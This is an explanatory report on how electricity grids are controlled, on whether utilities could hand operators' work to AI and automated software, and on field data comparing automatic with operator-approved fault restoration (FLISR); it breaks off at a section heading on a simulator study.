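# Human experts and automated grid control: whether utilities can run AI systems without skilled operators

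## How a power grid is controlled and what already runs without people

An electricity grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from producers to consumers. It stores very little energy compared with what flows through it, so production must match consumption from moment to moment. Automatic devices have done part of this balancing since the early twentieth century, and people do much of the rest. An operator is a trained person in a control room who monitors the grid and can order or approve actions on it. A system operator is the organisation that runs a transmission grid, the high-voltage part that moves power over long distances. Examples include RTE in France, TenneT in the Netherlands and NESO in Britain.

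Whether software could take over the operators' remaining work depends on the task, especially on how much time it allows. Some decisions must be made within a tenth of a second, and no person has ever made them. Others take weeks of planning and many telephone calls.

### What has to stay within limits

Most large generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Small deviations are normal and harmless, but a large fall can damage turbines. Power stations disconnect to prevent this, which removes more supply and deepens the fall.

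Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place on the grid. Excessive voltage strains insulation, while low voltage can keep falling until it collapses and the grid can no longer deliver the power that customers try to draw. Generators, capacitors and similar equipment hold voltage up by supplying reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing net work.

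Lines and transformers can also carry only so much power, mostly because current heats metal. A hot line sags and may touch a tree. Power spreads over all available paths according to their electrical properties, so when one line drops out, its flow shifts at once to neighbouring lines. System operators therefore try to run the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single large component.

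### The control tasks, from fastest to slowest

**Protection (fractions of a second).** A protection relay measures current and voltage at a line, transformer or generator, and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. On high-voltage lines this usually takes around a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the thresholds beforehand. By the time an alarm reaches the control room, the breaker has already opened. Many relays then close the breaker again after a short pause, because faults such as those caused by lightning often clear by themselves. Operators once had to reconnect every line by hand (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022, *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*). Other devices respond to the state of the wider grid. Under-frequency relays carry out load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest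 of the grid, within about 0.2 to 3 seconds. Operators cannot overrule any of this while it happens. They can only block automatic reclosing in advance, for instance while a crew works near a line, or decide afterwards whether to reconnect.

**Frequency control (seconds).** The first response to a small imbalance comes from governors, devices that open a turbine's valves when it slows down. Their response is proportional. With a common setting, in which a 5 percent change in frequency would move a unit across its whole range, a drop of 0.1 hertz on a 50-hertz grid (0.2 percent) raises a 500-megawatt unit by 4 percent of its capacity, or 20 megawatts. That halts the fall but leaves the frequency below target. Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre, then restores it. Every few seconds the program calculates an error for its area:

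error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − target frequency)

B is the area's expected response in megawatts per hertz. Suppose exports are 40 megawatts below schedule, the frequency is 0.02 hertz low and B is 1,000. The error is −40 − 20 = −60, so the program signals power stations to produce about 60 megawatts more. The operator sees the error and the signals, and can take a unit off automatic control or give instructions manually if the program fails.

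**Economic dispatch (minutes).** Dispatch means instructing power stations, batteries and other units to raise or lower their output. The inputs are a demand forecast, each unit's price or cost, and its technical limits. For example, unit A might offer 120 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour, B 80 at $60, and C 50 at $120. The cheapest way to meet a demand of 150 megawatts is to run A at its full 120 and B at 30, for $5,400 an hour, and keep C in reserve. In many markets, software does this calculation for hundreds of units every few minutes and sends out the results. An operator can correct the forecast, hold a unit at a fixed output, or override the software's instruction to a unit.

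**Congestion management (minutes to a day).** A line or transformer is congested when it carries, or is forecast to carry, more power than its limit. If the line out of unit A could take only 100 megawatts, B would have to supply 50, and meeting the same demand would cost $6,000 an hour. Topology actions, which switch lines or substation connections so that power flows along different paths, are sometimes a cheaper remedy. Software finds congestion by simulating the loss of each important component in turn. The operator often chooses the remedy, because a switching action that relieves one line can add load to another or interfere with planned work. A dispatch program that includes line limits handles part of the congestion by itself, and the operator can tighten a limit that looks too high.

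**Outage planning and restoration (hours to weeks).** Owners of lines and power stations ask the system operator for permission to take equipment out of service. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) receives most of these requests in spring and autumn. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes how CAISO's operators and engineers check each request against internal records, run simulations and watch the effect on the market. They can refuse or postpone the work. If reclosing does not clear a fault, an operator has to find out what is damaged, send a crew and restore supply by rerouting power around the damaged section. On local networks, software may do the rerouting. Restoration after a storm or a large blackout can take days, and operators rebuild the grid in steps, matching each block of customers to available generation.

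In most control centres, operators still switch equipment by hand, study the network before outages and step in during emergencies, according to Marot and colleagues, who work for RTE, TenneT, a power industry research institute and Delft University of Technology. They expect faults that automatic reclosing does not clear to become the only process people manage in real time. This is a forecast from advocates of more automation, but the trend behind it is well established. Automatic systems have already taken over continuous security checks, most of the routine balancing and much of the reconnecting, and voltage control is becoming automatic too.

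### An operator's shift

Control rooms run day and night. At the start of a shift, the outgoing operators tell their replacements which lines are out, which are due back, what weather is expected, and which power stations have problems. Operators then spend much of their time monitoring the grid and carrying out planned switching. To make a line safe for repair, an operator opens its breakers remotely, and a crew on site isolates and earths it. The operator and crew confirm their steps to each other by telephone or radio before anyone touches the line. Power station staff call to report faults or ask for changes. Operators in neighbouring control rooms also call, because power flows between their areas. In North America, control room operators must be certified.

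The main tool is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from substations and sends switching commands back. The energy management system, a collection of programs, runs on top of it. One program, the state estimator, calculates the most likely voltages and flows across the grid from measurements that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Another uses that estimate to test what would happen if a component failed. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, listed fourteen kinds of critical systems and tools, from market software to FM radio, and found few links between them. Operators have to look at several outputs separately and combine the information in their heads.

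This is hardest when it matters most, during a major disturbance, which can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, many of them caused by a single event. Upgrades to the network's protection and control equipment make it harder still, because they usually send more data points to the control room. The tools can also fail under strain. In *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*, an account of a summer spell of heat, lightning and wildfire, CAISO acknowledges that some older tools had struggled to give accurate or timely results in similar conditions two years earlier.

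Repetitive work during quiet periods bores operators, and bored people make mistakes, so Cassiadoro and colleagues consider such work a good candidate for at least partial automation. Other tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must remain able to. Training simulators exist largely for these tasks. They reproduce the control-room displays using a model of the grid, so a crew can practise handling a blackout or a failed restoration without cutting off anyone's power.

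### Stations without staff

Many hydropower stations have nobody on site for most of the day. A remote operator, often responsible for several stations along a river, sends a command to start. Automatic controllers in the station open the water inlet, bring the turbine up to speed, match it to the grid's frequency and close the breaker. The station sends measurements of water level, temperature, vibration and output to the control centre. If a bearing overheats, a local device shuts the machine down at once and raises an alarm, and a technician may have to drive out before it can start again. Unattended water-pumping stations work similarly, with level sensors starting and stopping the pumps.

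An unstaffed station still depends on people, because its owner supervises it from elsewhere and keeps a crew on call. Such stations do show that routine sequences can run reliably with no one nearby, provided that the machine has a safe state to fall back on. For a turbine, that state is simply being stopped. A transmission grid has no equivalent, because stopping it causes a blackout.

### Three degrees of human involvement

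In a human-in-the-loop system, the software proposes an action and a person must approve it before it happens. For example, FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) software finds a fault on a local network, isolates it and reroutes power around it. It is human-in-the-loop when the utility has set it to wait for an operator's approval.

With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change it. Automatic generation control, for example, sends out signals every few seconds without anyone approving them, but an operator sees them and can take over.

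A system is fully automated when no person approves or continuously watches its individual actions, even if people designed and configured it. A protection relay is the clearest example. An engineer calculated its settings, perhaps years ago, and a technician tests it occasionally.

These labels describe individual tasks, not whole grids. One control room will have tasks of all three kinds, and a utility can move the same software from one kind to another by changing a setting. A decision-support tool leaves even more to the operator. It analyses the grid and recommends actions, but the operator has to carry out any they agree to.

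### Rules, optimisation and machine learning

The power industry uses the term "AI" loosely. Kroposki (2025) writes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that energy systems have used AI for decades, and includes the expert systems that preceded machine learning. How these programs reach a decision matters more than whether they are called AI.

Fixed rules are conditions and actions that a person wrote down, such as opening a breaker if the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Engineers can read a rule, test it and predict what it will do, but it may fail in situations its author did not foresee.

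In mathematical optimisation, a solver searches for the answer that best meets a goal within a set of constraints. The dispatch sum above is a small example. People don't specify what each unit should do, but they can inspect the goal, constraints and data. The answer is only as good as these inputs. ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that most anomalies in its market prices came from wrong input data to its dispatch software.

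A machine learning program adjusts its own parameters by working through examples, or by trial and error with rewards and penalties. It can find patterns that no engineer would have written as a rule, but it can also fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. ERCOT notes that its models would need continual tuning because the grid keeps changing. It lists further problems with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. These problems include scarce training data about power systems and a poor fit with physical principles.

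A good record for one kind of program is therefore weak evidence for another. Decades of correct relay operations show that simple, well-tested rules can act alone on a narrow task, but they provide little evidence about a neural network that chooses topology actions. In practice, systems also combine these kinds of program. An optimiser may use a learned forecast, and a rule-based check may then screen the optimiser's instructions, so a failure can start in any of the three.

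### AI tools in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

The clearest use of machine learning is in forecasting. ERCOT uses it to predict how much energy the batteries on its grid hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. One forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps, others look a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and all update hourly. The system averages several models and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. Staff read the forecasts, and the tools do not issue commands. ERCOT also lists price-anomaly detection among its current uses, but by its own description the working tool was still rule-based, some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months, and a machine-learning replacement was in development. Faster real-time grid optimisation and language models that recommend load shedding in an emergency appear only as possibilities.

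In California, CAISO has been piloting a language-model assistant for outage requests with the software firm OATI. It looks for anomalies in a request, finds similar past cases and the relevant procedures, and recommends next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, both of CAISO, state that its suggestions remain advisory and that operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that operators tested its four agents (separate programs that each do part of the job) one at a time before they were combined, because such systems can make things up. According to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the platform now processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the human reviewers start work. That figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how well the platform catches bad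 requests.

Britain's NESO has targeted decisions closer to real time. Its *Volta* project for a scheduling adviser, budgeted at £1 million from May 2025 to February 2026, covers choosing generating units from a day ahead to four hours ahead. A parallel project, the *Volta* real-time demand predictor, had a budget of £1.6 million. NESO is also developing an optimiser for dispatch instructions with Tapestry, a venture inside Alphabet's innovation lab. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) presents the whole programme as an aid to decisions in the control room. The page dates from June 2025, so it is better evidence of what NESO intended than of what operators were using a year later.

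AI assistants for operators are further from daily use. The US national laboratory NREL built eGridGPT, a language model meant to support control-room decisions, and described its work as the first research effort of this kind. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The funding is for development, and none of the tools described here switches a line or dispatches a power station on its own.

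Among utilities more widely, the established uses of AI are forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, Wilden found in October (*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, 2026). Uneven results and the lack of an audit trail hold back more ambitious uses. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, which steps it had taken and why.

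## Three positions on whether skilled operators are needed

Protection relays open breakers without anyone's approval, and nobody proposes to change that. The disagreement is about slower work, such as relieving congested lines, dispatching power stations and restoring supply after a fault. Some researchers and system operators want a person to decide on every significant action. Others want people to set goals, watch performance and take over when needed, rather than approve each action. A third group would let software carry out well-tested functions without live supervision. These positions do not divide neatly by organisation, and RTE has staff working on all three arrangements for different tasks.

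### Operators should keep the decision

Marot, Rozier and colleagues, all at RTE, gave an early statement of this view in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020). They considered a fully autonomous grid and rejected it because running a large critical system takes coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which they thought only people could reasonably supply at the time.

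Part of their reasoning is that operators use detailed knowledge of their own part of the grid to study the situation, try remedies in a simulator and adapt them, rather than picking from a list of prepared responses. Renewable energy keeps changing the power flows, so last year's remedy may not work this year. Some of the relevant facts may also be missing from the software's data. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists fire risk, the Olympics, accidents and protests among the things that can disrupt operations. An operator may hear of a protest by telephone before anyone enters it into a system, and faster computation will not help if the software's model leaves out the decisive fact.

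Coordination is a separate reason to keep skilled operators. Several operators act on one interconnected grid, and a switching action that helps one area can harm its neighbour. People can settle such conflicts by talking and explain afterwards who decided what.

Marot and colleagues also relied on a now dated view of AI. They likened deep learning to fast human intuition, good at recognising patterns but unable to reason about causes. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), also from RTE, describes language-model agents that break a grid study into steps, run the simulations and summarise the results. In preliminary tests, some on grids as large as RTE's, an agent completed a multi-step analysis of component failures. Software can evidently now do much deliberate reasoning, so the case for operators has to rest on missing information,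 coordination and accountability. Picault and Goubet still conclude that agents should assist experts rather than replace them, and that people should explicitly validate critical actions. Their work covers grid studies, not live control, and they had not yet measured how often the agents were right.

Marot and colleagues wanted operators to go on solving problems by hand, not just approve what the software recommends, because they feared that operators would come to rely on persuasive recommendations and lose their expertise. They conceded that human judgement has serious faults, including overconfidence, fixing on the first piece of information and ignoring bad news. To address these faults, they proposed an assistant that filters information and suggests actions. They presented a design rather than an experiment, so their work gives no evidence that an operator with an assistant outperforms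 the software alone.

Marot's later work accepts more automation but still keeps people in charge overall. The 2020 paper already allowed that software might take over some tasks, and by 2025 Marot had co-written two papers that go further. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) include full AI-based control among three possible arrangements, but they want AI to enhance human decisions. Mussi and colleagues accept that full autonomy may be desirable for certain tasks, but they want final decisions to remain under human supervision. Because both papers have many authors, they are better evidence of what each group could agree on than of a change in Marot's own views.

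### Operators should set goals and take over when needed

Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues (2019), in *The future role of human operators in highly automated electric power systems*, reviewed the literature to ask whether safe operation needs human guidance at all. They concluded that operators will remain essential in extreme grid conditions. The rest of the time, automation would do more of the work and the operator's tasks would change. This division of labour assumes that software can handle routine conditions, that people handle exceptional ones better, and that operators can take over in time.

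*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that more autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and regain control in time, and if they keep authority over high-consequence decisions. A person supervises the software while the system is stable, but in a large-scale failure the software must again wait for approval. This is difficult because it demands the most from people during a failure, when they have the least time.

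The European project AI4REALNET studies several degrees of autonomy side by side, for electricity, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. According to CORDIS's progress report, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project aims to develop trustworthy decision-making methods based on machine learning and to help researchers validate them in open simulators with realistic scenarios. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, and had built agents that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

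Leyli-abadi and colleagues define the project's three arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Gathers and combines information, and may suggest good options | Carries out every action |
| Co-learning | Observes, decides and acts alongside the operator, or gives advice | Works in parallel, or accepts, rejects or changes the advice |
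| Full AI-based control | Runs simple functions by itself | Combines these functions to complete a task, and steps in after a fault |

"Full AI-based control" is a slightly misleading name, because someone still decides which functions to use and for what purpose. This is closer to a human on the loop than to full automation. After a fault, the system must be able to fall back to less automation and let the operator control individual actions.

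Mussi and colleagues call the person in this role a "director", who gives instructions to one or more AI agents that divide up the work. For example, the director might ask for a certain line to stay below 90 percent of its limit until a repair crew finishes, and let the software choose between switching and batteries. They want the role to be active because people who only watch a machine soon lose vigilance, tire, and eventually lose the skills they do not use. They argue from human-factors research that directing would keep people engaged, but they do not report a trial with grid operators who directed for months and then had to take over.

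TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room, leaves operators in full control. The optimiser searches for several different plans to prevent congestion in the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operator chooses one and carries it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a TenneT researcher, would explore more advanced arrangements only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

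### Tested functions should run unattended

Benjamin Kroposki of NREL describes a grid that makes its own decisions and delivers electricity without an operator in Microgrid Knowledge's *The Quick-Thinking, Self-Driving Energy Grid of the Future*. The main argument is scale. Kroposki told Utility Dive that the concept involves controlling hundreds of millions of devices, second by second. *Autonomous Energy Grids* lists solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps among these devices. If 100 million of them each changed their output once an hour, there would be almost 28,000 changes a second, far too many for any control room to approve.

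NREL proposes to automate less than the phrase "without an operator" suggests. Local controllers would each manage a cluster of devices, and the clusters would coordinate with one another. NREL argues that data from so many devices would otherwise overwhelm central operators, so its plan still includes them. The software would use both optimisation and machine learning. By 2022, NREL had taken the idea from concept to experiments on laboratory hardware, which is still far from running a public grid.

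RTE already uses a more modest system on the French grid, called NAZA (new adaptive zonal automaton). According to Parisot's *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025), each installation covers about ten substations on the 63- and 90-kilovolt network. It measures the power flows, predicts how they would respond to various actions, and calculates the best sequence of actions. It then carries out only the first step, measures again and recalculates. NAZA uses optimisation rather than machine learning. RTE's research plan for 2025 to 2028 (RTE, 2025) includes examples of the actions, such as charging a battery or opening a breaker within 5 seconds and limiting a site's output within 45. Nobody approves each action, but the control centre sets NAZA's targets, and operators there have a display for the system. NAZA therefore has a human on the loop when someone watches that display and is fully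 automatic otherwise.

Speed is a good reason for leaving people out of such a loop. Mussi and colleagues use a measure called the last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes and a power station needs eight minutes to change its output, the operator has two minutes to decide. If the line will disconnect in 60 seconds and the remedy takes 45, only 15 seconds remain, and an operator who still has to read the alarm and run a simulation will usually be too late. Consistency matters too. Two experienced operators may choose different remedies for the same overload, while an optimiser like NAZA gives the same answer to the same inputs, even when that answer is wrong.

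RTE also has financial reasons. For the past five years it has built less high-voltage network than renewable power stations would need at their peak, and has paid them to reduce output when lines would overload. In its ten-year network plan, RTE (2025) expects the yearly cost of adjusting power stations' output to avoid congestion will rise from about €150 million in 2024 to about €500 million in 2035. It accepts this because building more lines would cost more, and it is installing automatic controllers (NAZA) to make the reductions across whole zones. The French energy regulator, CRE (2026), found that their installation was speeding up. Japan also reduces renewable output automatically to limit grid building, according to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026).

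Preliminary studies suggest that RTE could avoid a further €2–3 billion of investment by 2040 if it had real-time help with congestion at the next voltage level up. RTE expects this help to combine automatic controllers with tools that let operators decide quickly. In 2020, Marot and colleagues similarly hoped that their assistant would limit the rise in operating costs to a few percent instead of a doubling. In all these cases, the savings come from using the existing grid more intensively, not from cutting operators' wages. That requires fast software but does not necessarily require removing the operators.

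There is less evidence that operators are scarce. Picault and Goubet mention that expert operators have little time to mentor newcomers, and Marot and colleagues note that an operator can need months to learn a different part of the grid. In *The Future of the Grid*, a survey of power professionals by the industry supplier Doble, 73 percent reported pressure from their leadership to adopt AI, and 16 percent were focusing on keeping existing talent engaged. Neither figure measures a shortage of operators. A shortage would also make automation harder, because someone has to configure and test the software.

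### What Nordic operators think

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, questioned 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, gives detailed results from what appears to be the same questionnaire. Converted from percentages into people, they are:

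| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated support tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Today's tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with today's tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The automation they had in mind was mostly software for balancing the grid and calculating its capacity, not machine learning. Nordic system operators are shortening the trading period from 60 minutes to 15, and software is taking over the activation of some reserves, which operators used to arrange by telephone. One balancing engineer thought everything would have to become automatic because nobody could repeat the current manual work every 15 minutes.

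Several respondents complained that new tools arrive with bugs and without proper training. One doubted that operators want to become experts in finding faults in algorithms. Another, who considered manual operation obsolete, still asked, "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh?" An engineer on duty said the future role would be to take over when the tools fail, and wanted more training for rare events. Two expected control rooms to need more people.

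These answers are useful accounts from individual operators but weak statistical evidence. Svensson sent the questionnaire through a contact at each system operator, and some contacts never replied, so the number of people who received it is unknown. Operators with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Even if the 15 respondents were a random sample, finding 9 optimists would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The respondents also did different jobs. Balancing engineers described large changes in their work, while switching engineers reported none. A questionnaire about attitudes also cannot show whether operators perform better with more automation.

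### Five questions that divide the positions

Human approval improves results if it prevents more outage time than it adds through delay. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions to restore supply, and 10 of them are wrong, each adding 100,000 customer-minutes without electricity. Operators who catch six of the ten save 600,000 customer-minutes. But if checking delays each of the 990 good actions by two minutes while 500 customers wait, it adds 990,000 customer-minutes, and approval does more harm than good. If each mistake added 200,000 customer-minutes instead, the same operators would save 1.2 million, and approval would help. Evidence that operators reject bad proposals much more often than good ones, and that the benefit outweighs the delay, would support requiring approval. Evidence that they accept nearly everything, or that the proposals they reject would have worked better, would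 support letting the software act without it. Field records of fault restoration and British dispatch can help test this if the compared cases were equally difficult.

A long record of good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of whether AI can cope with unfamiliar events. A fair test would give the software and operators the same failures, of kinds the developers had not prepared for. The case for autonomy would be stronger if the software did at least as well as the operators, or detected that it had reached its limits early enough to hand over safely. If it confidently took wrong actions that experienced operators would have avoided, that would strengthen the case for keeping people in charge.

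The case for supervision depends heavily on whether people can take over after long inactivity. Researchers could have operators supervise a reliable system for months, then give them an unannounced failure in a simulator and time their first correct action. If most acted before it was too late, supervision would look workable. If they did not, both rival positions would gain support. One response would be to have operators make decisions every day to stay in practice, and another would be to build systems that reach a safe state without them.

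All sides agree that people should set the goals, but they disagree about which people should do it and when. Someone has to choose how NAZA weighs overloads against lost renewable output and the cost of each action. Engineers can do this in advance, or operators can adjust goals and limits during a shift. The director's role would be worth having if operators' adjustments regularly prevented overloads or saved money. If fixed settings did just as well through storms, repairs and changing seasons, it would be enough for engineers to review them occasionally. No experiment can settle how much blackout risk to accept for cheaper electricity, because that is partly a political choice.

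Marot and colleagues want the operators of critical systems to remain responsible for failures. That is reasonable if the operator had the time and information to refuse a bad action. An operator with 15 seconds to check a complicated proposal has little control, and may take the blame for a decision that the software effectively made. If investigators could reconstruct automatic decisions from logs and trace each failure to a design, a setting or a maintenance error, the utility could answer for the system much as it does for its relays. If they repeatedly could not, there would be a stronger case for requiring a person to understand and approve each important action beforehand.

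## Restoring supply after a fault: automatic switching compared with operator approval

Local networks are a good place to measure what is lost by requiring an operator's approval, because utilities run much the same fault-restoration software, FLISR, with and without that approval. The versions described here follow programmed rules and calculate power flows. They do not use machine learning.

### From the fault to the tie switch

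A local network carries power from substations along lines called feeders, each of which may serve a thousand customers or more. Switches divide each feeder into sections, and a tie switch, which normally stays open, links the feeder to a neighbouring one. Without this second route, fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) can help a crew find the fault but cannot restore supply to customers beyond it.

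Suppose a tree falls across the middle of a feeder.

1. A relay detects the surge of current and opens a breaker, which cuts off the customers beyond it. A recloser, a breaker that closes again by itself, then restores power briefly in case the tree has dropped clear. It may try two or three times within about 30 seconds before locking open, according to EPRI's *Reclose Blocking Automated*. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry.)
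2. FLISR compares measurements from sensors along the feeder. The fault lies between the last sensor that registered the surge and the first that did not.
3. FLISR opens the switches on either side of the damaged section.
4. It checks whether the neighbouring feeder can carry more load. If so, it closes the tie switch to resupply customers beyond the damage, and closes the breaker to resupply those ahead of it. Customers on the damaged section wait for the repair.

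Restoring supply after a fault usually takes less than a minute with automatic switching. It can take five minutes or more if an operator has to approve the switching, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014).

The technical difference between manual and automatic modes is small. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode*, part of the manual for a widely sold product, describes a manual mode in which the software works out the plan and the operator has to execute it, and an automatic mode in which the software does both. A utility can set the mode for the whole system and for each feeder, and if the two settings differ, the more cautious one applies. The utility can also let a feeder supply its neighbours after a fault while keeping FLISR from acting on faults on that feeder.

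Automatic mode still leaves work for operators. If a plan would overload equipment, the software will not carry it out until an operator has reviewed it, according to Oracle's *Manage Automatic Fault Recovery (FLISR)* (2021). If a switch does not respond, the software retries a set number of times and then marks the step as failed. A utility can set FLISR to turn off during load shedding so that it does not reconnect customers the utility has deliberately cut off. Operators therefore handle the faults that the software's rules could not resolve, so a simple comparison of the two modes within one utility could make operators look slower than they are.

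### How the five-minute threshold changes the result

Take a fault that cuts off 2,000 customers. FLISR can reroute power to 1,200 of them, and the other 800 wait 90 minutes for the repair. If rerouting takes *t* minutes, the customer minutes of interruption (CMI) are:

CMI = 800 × 90 + 1,200 × *t*

The number of customers interrupted (CI) includes all 1,200 rerouted customers if *t* is more than five minutes, and none otherwise.

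| Rerouting | CI | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| None before the repair | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| After 6 minutes | 2,000 | 79,200 |
| After 4 minutes | 800 | 76,800 |
| After 1 minute | 800 | 73,200 |

The US power industry treats interruptions longer than five minutes as "sustained" and counts shorter ones separately. An operator who takes six minutes instead of one therefore more than doubles customers interrupted (CI), but adds only 8 percent to customer minutes interrupted (CMI). An operator who takes four minutes matches the automatic system on CI. The five-minute threshold doesn't correspond to any particular change for customers.

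The five-minute delay for approval adds 6,000 customer-minutes of outage. Suppose a bad plan would overload the neighbouring feeder and cut off its 2,000 customers for an hour, adding 120,000 customer-minutes. Approval then reduces total outage time if operators stop more than one such plan in every 20 operations.

### What 266 operations showed

The U.S. Department of Energy collected results from 266 FLISR operations at five American utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. Its detailed figures compare the two modes:

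| | Automatic | Operator-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| CI without FLISR (estimated) | 231,799 | 230,388 |
| CI with FLISR | 104,781 | 148,917 |
| Reduction in CI | 55% | 35% |
| CMI without FLISR (estimated) | 20.7 million | 15.0 million |
| CMI with FLISR | 9.8 million | 7.9 million |
| Reduction in CMI | 53% | 47% |

As in the worked example, the gap is wide for CI and narrow for CMI. The size of the CMI gap is also plausible. Without FLISR, the average customer in the operator-initiated group would have lost about 65 minutes, so the 6 percent gap is about 4 minutes. If FLISR could reroute half of the customers, an approval delay of about seven or eight minutes would produce the whole gap. But operators can't have taken that long every time, because CI fell by 35 percent, and it would hardly have fallen if they had always taken more than five minutes.

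That does not prove that approval caused the gap, because nobody assigned faults to the two modes at random. The mode depended largely on the utility. CenterPoint, in Houston, required approval throughout, while Duke, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran automatically. NSTAR, in the Boston area, switched modes during the project. Pepco Holdings had put its equipment on its worst-performing feeders, and CenterPoint had put much of its equipment in central Houston and the industrial area along the ship channel. Even without FLISR, the average customer would have lost power for about 89 minutes in the automatic group and 65 in the approval group, so the faults or the networks must have differed.

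The kind of fault mattered almost as much as whether an operator had to approve the switching. FLISR cut the number of customers interrupted by 55 percent when a fault had interrupted part of a feeder, and by 37 percent when it had interrupted the whole feeder. The study doesn't include the number of faults of each kind handled in each mode. If a larger share of the faults handled with operator approval were whole-feeder faults, that would explain some of that mode's worse result.

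The baseline is also uncertain, because the utilities had to estimate how each outage would have gone without FLISR. Errors in those estimates could widen or narrow the gap. The headline totals also conflict with the detailed figures. The headline saving is 38 million customer-minutes, but the detailed figures give only 36 million for all the outages without FLISR. They imply a saving of about 18 million customer-minutes and about 208,000 fewer customers interrupted, compared with 270,000 in the headline. The percentages match the detailed figures, so they are more trustworthy than the headline totals.

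Automatic switching very probably reduces CI, because the mechanism is simple, but the 20-point gap is a poor estimate of the size of the reduction. The study also does not report how many bad plans the operators stopped, so its comparison leaves out the benefit of operator approval.

### Other field data

Chattanooga's Electric Power Board (EPB), a city-owned utility in Tennessee, had about 1,200 automatic switches working by spring 2012. Excluding major storms, the average customer's time without power fell from 112 to 62 minutes a year between 2010 and 2015, and the number of interruptions fell from 1.42 to 0.69 a year, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview*. The average interruption grew longer, from 79 to 90 minutes, because automation mostly removed the shorter ones. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the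 switches from that of other changes in those years.

Glass, Melin and colleagues, in *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study*, estimated that automation reduced the number of customers with a sustained outage from 72,622 to 32,043 during a severe storm in July 2012. They assumed that the automatic switches had restored everyone whose outage lasted less than five minutes. Some of the credit belongs to operators, who were the backup when the automation failed. When a circuit failed to restore itself, an operator could review the options and switch it remotely, generally in two or three minutes. Skilled operators with good remote controls can therefore restore power in less than five minutes.

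The estimate of the time saved is less convincing. EPB assumed that manual switching would have taken three crew-hours on each of 56 feeders, so ten crews sharing the work would have needed 16.8 hours. But the reported saving of 4.9 million customer-minutes is only about two hours for each of the 40,579 customers. Glass and colleagues do not explain the difference.

*Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (T&D World, 2026) gives more recent figures. The Californian utility PG&E installed FLISR on about 30 percent of its circuits and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outage. Alabama Power estimates that FLISR has spared more than a million customers a sustained outage. National Grid had about 9 percent of its New York customers on FLISR circuits by March 2025 and wants to reach 60 percent. Like the older figures, these indicate that FLISR reduces outages, but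 they don't separate automatic from operator-approved switching, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gap found in 2013 and 2014.

Networks have also changed since then. Brian Deaver of EPRI told T&D World that solar panels, batteries and other sources within a feeder make it much harder to isolate a fault and restore supply, because power no longer comes only from the substation. He added that FLISR has no standard performance test. A good record on older feeders may therefore overstate how well automatic mode would work on new ones.

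### Six operators in a simulator

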